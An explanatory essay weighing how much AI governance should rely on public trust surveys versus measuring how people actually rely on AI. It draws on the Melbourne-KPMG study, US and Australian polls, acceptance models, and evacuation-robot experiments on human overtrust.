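# How Much AI Governance Should Rely on Surveys of Trust in AI

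## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Pollsters, academics and consulting firms regularly survey people about how much they trust artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, regulators and companies cite the results when they argue for new rules, set targets, or try to explain why people are slow to adopt a system. Researchers disagree about how much weight the surveys deserve in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, regulators and internal company rules that determine how people build and use AI. Some want the surveys to guide policy. Others would rather measure what people do with AI, or examine the systems and their makers without considering public attitudes.

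*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a review of 83 experimental papers, lists the European Commission, the G20 and the governments of the United States, Estonia and France among the bodies that have stressed trust in the design of AI. A February 2026 poll by YouGov and the Economist (YouGov, 2026) found that 58% of Americans trust AI not much or not at all, although 63% had used it. In September, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

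Any argument about these figures needs three words that everyday speech tends to blur, namely trust, reliance and trustworthiness.

### A doctor and a scan reader

A radiologist might read chest scans with help from an AI system that marks possible tumours. She decides what to write in the report.

Her trust is an attitude. The usual source for this view is Lee and See's review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. The definition would not apply to the radiologist if she could check each mark against a biopsy on the spot, because she would not be uncertain, or if a missed tumour harmed nobody, because she would have nothing at stake.

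Reliance is a behaviour. The radiologist relies on the system when she uses it or lets its marks shape her report. The system and the people who run it are trustworthy if they deserve trust for a given task. A system may be trustworthy on adult chest scans from one make of scanner and very poor on children's scans, regardless of how much the radiologist trusts it.

A radiologist can trust a scan reader without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that the effort outweighs the benefit. If the scan reader runs in a separate program that takes two minutes to load, a radiologist with sixty scans to clear before lunch may well skip it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to depend on a system they think little of. The radiologist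 would be in that position if the hospital sent her only the scans that the system had flagged.

Trust, the attitude, and reliance, the behaviour, can each be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's abilities. Overtrust exceeds those abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See's examples predate modern AI. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

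Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. How often a person agrees with the system does not show whether their reliance is appropriate. Suppose a system reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. One radiologist accepts the 90 right readings and rejects the ten wrong ones. Another accepts all ten wrong readings and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other ten. Both agree with the system on 90 scans, but the first makes no errors and the second makes twenty.

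Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which they place in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs ("it rarely misses a tumour") feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention ("I'll use it today"), and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that analyses the two definitions, links them through risk, with a person weighing trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive to arrive at trust as an intention. So the radiologist might think equally well of the system on Monday and Tuesday but be willing to rely on it only on Monday, because Tuesday's patients are sicker.

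### Turning an attitude into a number

Trust is a construct, meaning something researchers cannot observe directly. They measure it with items, which are single questions or statements that people rate. A set of items that together yield one score is a scale. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) asked American undergraduates to rate four statements about trust from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I could depend on an AI chatbot for assistance while I am learning"; the other three replaced "depend on" with "rely on", "count on" and "trust". Average ratings ranged from 3.28 to 3.48, a little above the midpoint.

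The items in a trust survey reflect how its researchers define trust. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how Americans picture AI, built a trust index from three beliefs: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure. It scored willingness to rely on AI separately. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look up health information, averaged eleven items into a single trust score that combines beliefs about AI with intentions to rely on it, share information with it and follow its advice.

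A scale should be reliable, which here means that its items draw consistent answers. (The word has nothing to do with reliance on AI.) The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For items with a similar spread of answers, alpha depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The four trust items that Pitts and Motamedi used have an alpha of .92, which implies an average correlation of about .74 between items. Researchers conventionally treat an alpha above .70 as satisfactory. For a given average correlation, alpha rises with the number of items, so long scales tend to look more reliable than short ones. If the items correlate at .5 on average, four of them give an alpha of .80 and eleven give .92.

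A trust scale is valid if it measures trust. A scale can be reliable without being valid. For example, a radiologist could answer four trust items consistently while thinking only of the time the system saves her, and her score would then reflect convenience. Researchers assess construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after, partly by checking that items correlate more strongly with others in their own scale than with items from other scales. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a relevant outcome. If trust guides reliance, radiologists with high trust scores should accept more of the system's readings than colleagues with low scores.

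### Polls, trust scales and acceptance studies

Policy debates draw on at least three kinds of survey and seldom stop to separate them.

An opinion poll asks a nationally representative sample a single question about AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to" do various things. For "make ethical decisions", 5% answered a great deal, 18% a fair amount and 36% not at all. For "make unbiased decisions", 8% answered a great deal and 24% a fair amount. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks how much of the time people think they can trust the information that AI generates, with answers from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever". It asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, so the results can be compared across years. Respondents to polls like these judge AI in general, each with their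 own idea of what that is.

A trust scale, such as the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, usually concerns one particular system, often one that respondents have just used in an experiment. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), a study of whether an AI's perceived national origin affects how well it persuades, participants rated eleven items such as "DiscoveryAI (ZhengheAI) is likely reliable", where the two names are for the same system under different guises. The items come from *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), where Choung, David and Ross wrote them to cover three qualities that make someone worth trusting: ability, benevolence (meaning well by the other person) and integrity. When 640 American adults answered the original version, which was about smart technologies in general, the benevolence and integrity items clustered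 together. Choung and colleagues therefore score two kinds of trust, "human-like" trust with six items and "functionality" trust with five.

An acceptance study combines several scales in one questionnaire and links them with a statistical model to explain why people do or don't intend to use a technology. The outcome is typically a set of items about intention, such as Pitts and Motamedi's "I plan to use an AI chatbot while learning in the future".

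### The technology acceptance model and its successors

Most acceptance studies descend from the technology acceptance model (TAM), which grew out of research on office computing in the 1980s. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed scales for perceived usefulness, with items such as "Using the system would improve my job performance", and perceived ease of use, with items such as "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me". Ease of use correlated with people's current use at .45 in one study and with their predicted future use at .59 in another. Usefulness correlated significantly more strongly in both, and Davis suspected that ease of use affects use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

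In TAM, the two beliefs lead to an intention to use the system, which leads to use. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), which Davis wrote with two colleagues, followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variance in how strongly people intended to use the system, and intention correlated with use at .63.

Rival models multiplied over the next decade, and Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, set out to merge them. They compared eight models with 32 constructs between them, on data from four organisations that they surveyed three times over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intentions. Their replacement, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), explained 69%, and 70% in two further organisations. It has four main determinants:

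- performance expectancy, close to Davis's usefulness
- effort expectancy, close to his ease of use
- social influence, the belief that people who matter think one should use the system
- facilitating conditions, the belief that the organisation and its equipment support use

In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), expected usefulness, expected ease of use and social influence affect people's intention to use a technology. Intention and facilitating conditions directly affect use. The strength of these links varies with gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary. Researchers often reuse the theory's survey items for AI with light rewording. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025), a study of employees, includes the items "I find AI useful in my job" and "I intend to use AI in the next month".

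Neither TAM nor UTAUT has trust among its core constructs, so researchers who add it must decide where it goes. Choung and colleagues placed it after ease of use and before usefulness and attitude. On their account, people who find a voice assistant easy to use come to trust it, then find it more useful and like it better, and so intend to keep using it. Pitts and Motamedi placed trust before both ease of use and usefulness, and added a direct path from trust to intention.

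The calculation in an acceptance study is easiest to follow in their results. They analysed answers from 229 students with partial least squares structural equation modelling (PLS-SEM), a method that combines the items of each scale into a weighted average and runs regressions among the averages. Each path in the model gets a coefficient, the predicted change in one construct, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay fixed. The direct path from trust to intention came out at 0.077, too small to tell apart from zero. Trust also reaches intention indirectly, and multiplying the coefficients along each route gives the size of its contribution:

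- through usefulness: 0.428 × 0.385 = 0.165
- through ease of use: 0.354 × 0.142 = 0.050
- through ease of use and then usefulness: 0.354 × 0.301 × 0.385 = 0.041

These add up to 0.256, the total indirect association that Pitts and Motamedi report. Claims such as "trust promotes the adoption of AI" often rest on a sum like this.

### What governance has to decide

In the scan reader example, legislators have to decide whether medical AI needs binding rules and how strict they should be. A regulator must decide whether the system may be sold for chest scans and what evidence of accuracy its maker has to supply. The hospital that buys it decides on human oversight, in which a person checks the system's output and can correct or stop it. The hospital must settle whether a radiologist has to sign off every reading and how many minutes she gets for each. A health ministry that has paid for the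 system may want to know why half of its hospitals leave it switched off.

These decisions call for different facts. The legislators want to know, among other things, what the public fears and will accept. The regulator has to establish whether the system is trustworthy, the hospital needs to know whether its doctors catch the system's mistakes, and the ministry wants to know whether people are willing to use it. If a hospital's radiologists rate the system 4 out of 5 on average on a trust scale, the ministry has a plausible clue about uptake. The same score helps the hospital with its sign-off rule only to the extent that trust scores predict what doctors do when the system's reading is wrong.

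## The case for letting trust surveys guide policy

Advocates of trust surveys argue that people who distrust AI will not use it, so a government that wants the benefits should find out who distrusts it and why. If half of a country's hospitals leave an AI scan reader switched off, the health ministry has wasted money, however good the system is. Advocates also make an argument from consent, which applies even to people who will never use an AI system themselves.

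### Uptake

Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) make the argument about uptake to the British government in *What the UK Thinks About AI*. They write for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, and draw on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults from May and June 2025. Nearly half had not used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images on request, in the past year. When Ipsos asked about barriers, 38% named a lack of trust in AI content, the most common answer.

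Genetically modified food is a precedent for public distrust limiting a technology. Its market remains small in many countries because the public turned against it, even though Gilbert and Zandermann think it could help with food scarcity. In public services, distrust can also make people less willing to share data with the state. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different sources and flag possible benefit fraud, until a court ruled the combination unlawful. The court warned of a "chilling effect", in which people share less data because they doubt that the law protects them.

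Policymakers can use trust surveys without trying to make people feel better about AI. Gilbert and Zandermann think marketing will fail, and ask ministers to test systems in real services, show openly whether they help, and improve the ones that don't. On this view, a low trust score is a reason to look for a fault, which may be in the system or in what people have heard about it.

### People who never chose to use AI

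A radiologist who uses AI software can close it, but her patient can't and may not know it is running. Gilbert and Zandermann call the patient's position "passive exposure", and they also apply the term to people whose benefit claims, job applications or places in a treatment queue depend partly on software. Usage data cannot show what these people think, because they don't use the software themselves, so somebody has to ask them.

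The public's views matter because rules on AI involve trade-offs that facts alone can't settle. An engineer can find out how many tumours a scan reader misses and how much time it saves, but not whether shorter waits justify the misses. The patients who run the risk have a strong claim to a say in that judgement. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, complain that European policy has lost sight of that claim. They counted 62 mentions of innovation and six of citizens in the European Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan. They contrast the plan with a survey of six countries, in which citizens did not favour deregulation.

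Legislators can learn very little from elections about what the public thinks of AI scan readers, because few people vote on AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by a progressive polling project, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, while 61% included inflation and the cost of living.

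Legislators who ignore surveys will mostly hear from the companies and campaigners who contact them. Survey answers are still a weak form of consent, because respondents give up nothing by answering, and those who want both strict rules and quick services never have to choose between them.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, provides the fullest evidence for both arguments. The team surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, a little over a thousand in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The company Dynata supplied the online panels, and the team matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region.

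The match was looser in some countries than in others. In Slovenia, people over 65 should have made up 27% of the sample but made up 11%. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree. The differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. Still, online panels are poor at reaching people who avoid technology, whose views matter most to the argument from consent.

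Each respondent answered questions about one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. The seven-item trust scale measured how willing respondents were to do things like rely on information from an AI system or share personal information with one. Gillespie and colleagues follow Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust, so their main figure measures an intention more than an attitude. A separate nine-item scale measured beliefs about AI, such as whether its output is accurate and whether it is safe to use.

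46% of people were willing to trust AI, while 58% saw it as trustworthy. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk, because relying on a system exposes people to harm in a way that thinking well of it does not. They lead with the 54% who are "wary" of trusting AI, but that group combines the 35% who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. A minister who wanted a positive headline could say just as accurately that more people were willing to trust AI than unwilling, by 46% to 35%.

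Respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in hiring and promotion (42%). The researchers assigned the applications at random, so the ten-point gap should reflect the application rather than who answered. Governments buy particular systems, so trust by application is useful to them in a way that the overall average is not.

The differences between countries were larger still. In advanced economies 39% were willing to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Nigeria had the highest figure, 79%, and Finland the lowest, 25%. Use followed the same broad pattern, with 92% of Nigerians and 55% of Finns using AI tools regularly. A chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern for use at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust and use, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both.

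"Regularly" here includes using an AI tool as little as once every few months. By that standard, 66% of the whole sample were regular users, but only 38% used AI weekly or daily.

Gillespie and colleagues found that half of Australians use AI regularly and 36% are willing to trust it, so at least 14% use it regularly without being willing to trust the application they were asked about. While 54% believed that AI systems are technically competent, 41% thought them safe and secure. Only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, and 77% thought regulation necessary. These findings are hard to reconcile with the simple argument that distrust keeps people from using AI. They are less of a problem for an argument based on consent, since many Australians use AI and want it more tightly regulated.

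### Change over time

A single survey gives a level, and levels depend heavily on wording. A survey that repeats the same questions can show movement. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and compared the answers to questions that had stayed the same or nearly so:

| In 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
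| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

The two samples contain different people, so the table describes populations and cannot show whether any one person changed their mind. It also gives evidence for both sides of the argument. Use of AI at work grew by 13 points while willingness to rely on AI fell by nine, so falling trust did not stop AI from spreading in those two years.

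An advocate of surveys can answer that this is why governments need them. A regulator who tracked only usage would have concluded that the two years were a success. Some of that use may be reluctant, since half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that trust fell because more people had used the tools and seen their mistakes. If so, the fall may have brought trust closer to the level the tools warranted, and a government that aimed to restore the 2022 figure would be making a mistake.

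### The model of what drives trust

The part of the study most directly relevant to policy is its statistical model of trust in AI and acceptance, meaning approval of the use of AI. The model has four predictors. The institutional one combines the belief that current rules keep AI safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to use AI in the public interest. The others are the benefits people expect, the risks that concern them, and their AI literacy (knowledge, training and confidence in using AI). Each predictor has a path to trust and another directly to acceptance. Trust has its own path to acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.43.

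Multiplying along the paths, as with Pitts and Motamedi's figures, gives each predictor's contribution through trust, and adding the direct path gives the total:

| Predictor | Path to trust | Through trust to acceptance | Direct path to acceptance | Total for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
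| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Confidence in rules and institutions has by far the strongest link to trust, and fear of the risks has almost none after controlling for the other predictors. The predictors explain 79% of the variance in trust and 72% in acceptance. On these results, a government that wants people to accept AI would do better to strengthen its laws than to reassure people about particular dangers.

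Gillespie and colleagues estimated the model with structural equation modelling on 46,524 respondents. Unlike PLS-SEM, this version uses a factor model, in which unobserved quantities such as trust and literacy, together with error, produce the answers to the items. The fit was good by the usual standards, with a comparative fit index of 0.94 (1 is perfect) and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.03 (0 is perfect). Good fit means that the model closely reproduces the correlations among the answers, but it does not show the direction of influence. People may think the rules are adequate because they already trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues state that readers should not infer causes from answers given at a single time, though they call the predictors "drivers" throughout.

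Two details in the study should make a minister careful with the 0.62 coefficient. First, one of the items about safeguards asks whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the AI in question. Agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust the AI, so the coefficient may partly reflect overlap between the two measures. Second, the average rating of existing rules was 4.0 out of 7 in both 2022 and 2024, while trust fell. If beliefs about the rules affect trust as strongly as they do in the model, something else must have lowered it.

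### What the authors ask of governments, and who paid

Gillespie and colleagues ask policymakers to find the gaps in current law, bring in national and international rules faster, and work with technical experts to make those rules enforceable. They also want governments to tell people what protections they already have, and to fund public training in AI and work against misinformation.

The advice about telling people follows from the finding that 83% of respondents were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country, although 43% thought the current rules adequate. The strongest predictor in the model therefore partly reflects the opinions of people who could not have named a rule. A government could raise that score with an advertising campaign, without changing the law. Gillespie and colleagues put better law first on their list and do not try to maximise trust. They describe the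 lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution" and warn that high trust can breed complacency.

KPMG has a commercial interest in the study's recommendations. It sells advice on adopting and governing AI, and the study recommends that organisations invest in AI governance, staff training and assurance (checks that a system does what its owner promises). KPMG International and KPMG Australia helped fund the work, and the advisory group included KPMG's global head of AI. The university team states that it ran the research independently, and it published at least one result unfavourable to KPMG. Respondents rated eight measures that might make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%, and a right to keep one's data out of the system came first, at 86%.

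Respondents said whether each safeguard would make them more willing to trust AI, without being told what it would cost or delay. For each safeguard, at least 74% said yes. These answers make a good case for having safeguards but give little help in choosing between them.

### An Australian department asks the public

The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* shows a government using surveys for its own planning. The department was preparing a briefing on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services, and it wanted surveys because it knew less about trust in the government's use of AI than about trust in AI or in public services. The briefing makes no recommendations, but the department expected it to help inform later decisions.

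Questions in a national survey of 5,039 people, weighted to match the population, were paired with an open consultation that anyone could answer, which drew 135 responses. In the survey, 57% said they knew nothing or only a little about AI. In the consultation, 12% put themselves in the two lowest groups and a third called themselves well informed. The questions differed in wording, but the gap bears on the argument from consent, because a government that relies on volunteers hears mainly from people who already follow the subject.

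In the national survey, which covered five government uses of AI, 42% of respondents trusted agencies to use it responsibly to speed up services. For personalised advice and service, 29% trusted them and 34% did not. Asked what mattered for trust, 73% called the protection of personal information very important, 64% said the same of keeping humans in control of decisions, and only about a third said it of tailored services. These results suggest that officials could start with faster processing and leave personalisation, which needs more personal data and which fewer people want, until later.

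Other results are easier to misuse. Among people who said they knew AI "very well", 70% trusted the government to use it for faster services, compared with 12% of people with no knowledge of it. Education would not necessarily close this gap, because some of it may come from differences in age and income. Trust fell from 58% among people under 25 to 27% among those over 65, and the Melbourne study found that young people and high earners are more likely both to have AI training and to trust AI.

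### Who wants rules

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show strong support for regulating AI. Navigator Research found that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October said the government does too little to regulate AI.

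The breakdown by use suggests that these figures reflect more than distrust of AI. In the California survey, 73% of daily users said the government does too little, against 76% of people who never use AI. Navigator found that 57% of people who say they love the technology want more regulation. So do 62% of frequent users, only four points below the national figure, even though frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI by 40% to 26%, while people who rarely or never use it were more anxious than hopeful by 58% to 11%.

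Part of the explanation may be that people want rules for the companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin name distrust of big technology firms as a key predictor of wanting regulation, and 71% of their respondents did not trust those firms at all to act in society's interest on data centres. Someone can think a chatbot is excellent and still want a regulator to oversee the company that makes it.

Trust in AI has some bearing on support for regulation. In the Melbourne study, Finland had the lowest trust and the most support for regulation, at 86%, while India, second only to Nigeria in trust, had the least, at 48%. But in the 17 countries with data for both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought regulation necessary was 71% in both years, while willingness to rely on AI fell by nine points. If a minister attributed the demand for regulation to distrust and tried to reduce it with training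 courses, most of the demand would probably remain.

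## The case for measuring what people do with AI

Surveys record what people say about AI, but researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction would rather record what people do with it, especially when it is wrong.

The argument for measuring what people do with AI starts with how harm comes about. Suppose an AI scan reader misses a tumour. If the radiologist accepts the reading, the patient goes home untreated. If she spots the tumour herself, the mistake takes a minute of her time. If the scan reader finds a tumour but she dismisses the mark, the patient is no better off than if the hospital had never bought the software. The radiologist's decision determines the patient's treatment, so a regulator who can observe that decision has little reason to ask how she feels about the system.

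The argument applies only where a person acts on an AI system's output. Software that rejects a benefit claim on its own can harm the claimant whatever officials think of it.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. In AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberate harm such as fraud, but here the user means well. Romeo and Conti (2025) explain in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that misuse can involve acting or failing to act. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she acts on a system's wrong mark without checking it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the system did not mark it. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of an Airbus A320, who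 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane.

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the target is. If ten of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a system that marks nine of them and a tenth of the healthy scans produces 108 marks, 99 of them false. A radiologist who finds nothing eleven times out of twelve will soon stop looking hard, and may dismiss some of the real tumours. If the system were less sensitive, marking seven of the ten tumours and 2% of the healthy scans, she would see about 27 marks, roughly one in four of them real. The system would miss two more tumours, but the radiologist might catch more overall because she would take the marks seriously.

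She would score low on a trust scale before the change, and a health ministry might send her on a training course even though the problem is the settings. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how it affects the people who work with the automation. A hospital that buys a scan reader and then doubles every radiologist's quota has made misuse likely before anyone has formed an opinion of the software.

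### Why more trust is the wrong target

If misuse and disuse are both faults, raising trust can't be a goal in itself, though it can sometimes help. Say a system reads 90 scans in 100 correctly, and radiologists cannot tell its good readings from its bad ones. If a campaign gets them to accept ten more readings in every hundred, on average nine of those will be correct and one wrong. That is a gain if accepting a wrong reading is about as bad as rejecting a right one. But if the wrong reading is a missed tumour, and rejecting a right one just means a second look, the campaign helps only if a missed tumour is less than nine times as bad as a second look, and few patients would agree that it is.

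For a system that is right 99 times in 100, the break-even figure rises from nine to 99, so the case for relying on AI gets stronger as AI improves. In both cases, whether to rely on the system depends on its accuracy and on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which trust surveys don't measure.

Radiologists would benefit more from being able to tell good readings from bad than from any campaign. Lee and See describe two qualities of trust that would help. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability, so a radiologist with good resolution would trust the system noticeably less after an update doubled its errors. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function, so a radiologist whose trust is specific might trust the system on adults' scans but doubt it on children's. A national poll about "AI" can't measure either quality.

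Some researchers who work on trust scales also see too much trust as a problem. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a test of the Trust in Automation Scale, opens with the point that trust beyond a system's ability can lead to complacency and misuse.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported how far people will follow a machine they have just seen fail. They told volunteers, most of them students, that a robot would lead them to a conference room, where they would read a magazine article and fill in a survey. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 people straight to the room and another 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice.

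Once a volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot lit up in red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was nearby and had exit signs. People in real emergencies sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits in favour of the entrance they know, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, so the volunteers should have been strongly inclined to leave the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

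The team then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, in three small variations with 16 more volunteers. Some saw the robot stop on the way to the room and heard a researcher say that it had broken down. In another variation, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World, in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. The five who did not follow it were all in the variations, so Robinette's remark in the university's announcement that "all of the volunteers" followed is true only of the first 26.

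These numbers are small. All thirteen people followed a robot that had just failed, but at the 95% confidence level that result is compatible with as many as a quarter of people refusing to.

Participants also may not have weighed the robot against the exit sign. Wagner reports in slides about this research, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that few participants noticed the sign, that they concentrated on the robot, and that they rated the emergency low on realism. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the team considered. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment. If they did not believe the fire was real, they had nothing at stake, and by Lee and See's definition their behaviour had little to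 do with trust.

A human-factors researcher would reply that a person who follows the robot out of politeness ends up at the same wrong exit as a person who trusts it. That is fair if people would also follow out of politeness in a real fire, but a staged fire can't show whether they would.

The same group had found something different online. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants to escape from two virtual mazes, with or without a robot guide. Reported trust was 53% lower when the robot guided badly, and it closely tracked whether people chose to use the robot. A regulator who had seen only these results would have expected the volunteers in the smoke to ignore a robot that had just got lost. One difference is that the online participants had to say before each maze whether they wanted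 the robot, while nobody asked the people in the hallway.

The Georgia Tech team set out to learn whether people would trust a rescue robot. Afterwards, Wagner suggested that a more important question might be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much".

### Later experiments

A person was controlling the robot in the smoke experiment, so the experiment shows how people treat a machine they believe is competent but provides no evidence about AI itself. Later researchers have found the same willingness to follow.

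In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be an unrelated experiment. They tested 112 people, alone or in groups, and 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. In an earlier simulated evacuation, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), the robot pointed one way while a crowd went another. People were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

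People can find a machine's advice on a judgement as hard to resist as its directions to an exit. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people judged from hard-to-read images whether figures were enemy combatants or civilians, then heard an artificial agent's opinion. They reversed their judgements when the agent disagreed, even though it disagreed at random and its disagreement therefore carried no information about the target. People deferred to an agent on a screen as much as to a physical robot, and only modestly more to the most human-like version than to the least. Holbrook's laboratory at UC Merced has since put people in virtual fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. In one study, more than half delayed leaving because a robot had told them to stay.

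Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experimental studies of over-reliance on AI, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Because they selected studies that looked for over-reliance, the review can't show how common it is, but it can help identify causes and remedies. Professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to check an answer affected reliance, as did trust. Explanations of the AI's output tended to make users more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate, and some reinforced misplaced trust. Getting people to put more effort into checking reduced complacency.

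The result on explanations is probably the best argument for this position. A company could test its explanations with a trust questionnaire and record a success while its users kept accepting the same mistakes.

### What regulators would have to collect

A regulator who took this view would want more from the maker of a scan reader than its accuracy in isolation. Radiologists would have to use the system in trials, at the pace of a normal working day, on scans where the regulator already knew the right answer. The maker would then report how many wrong readings they accepted and how many right ones they rejected. (How best to turn those counts into a score is a dispute of its own.)

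In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) similarly argues that simulation results for evacuation robots need support from experiments with real robots operating as they would in an emergency. He also expects that robots installed in buildings will need yearly testing, as other emergency equipment often does, because a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

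After approval, hospitals would record overrides, the cases in which a doctor rejects the system's output. Suppose radiologists override 10% of readings in spring and 2% in autumn. The system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. To find out which, the hospital has to compare accepted and rejected readings with the results of biopsies or later scans, but many patients whose scans are read as normal never have either.

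Such evidence is expensive and narrow. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries, while Robinette's team watched 42 people in one building. Realistic trials also face ethical limits. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that people who panic in a staged emergency can get hurt, and that an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. They turned to virtual reality partly for this reason, though they still planned to check its results against physical experiments.

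### Why people rely on a system they doubt

Researchers in this tradition concede that behaviour has many causes. Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, mental workload and risk influence whether people use automation, and that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely. Lee and See decline to define trust as a behaviour for much the same reason, since doing so would confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload and of people's confidence in their own skill.

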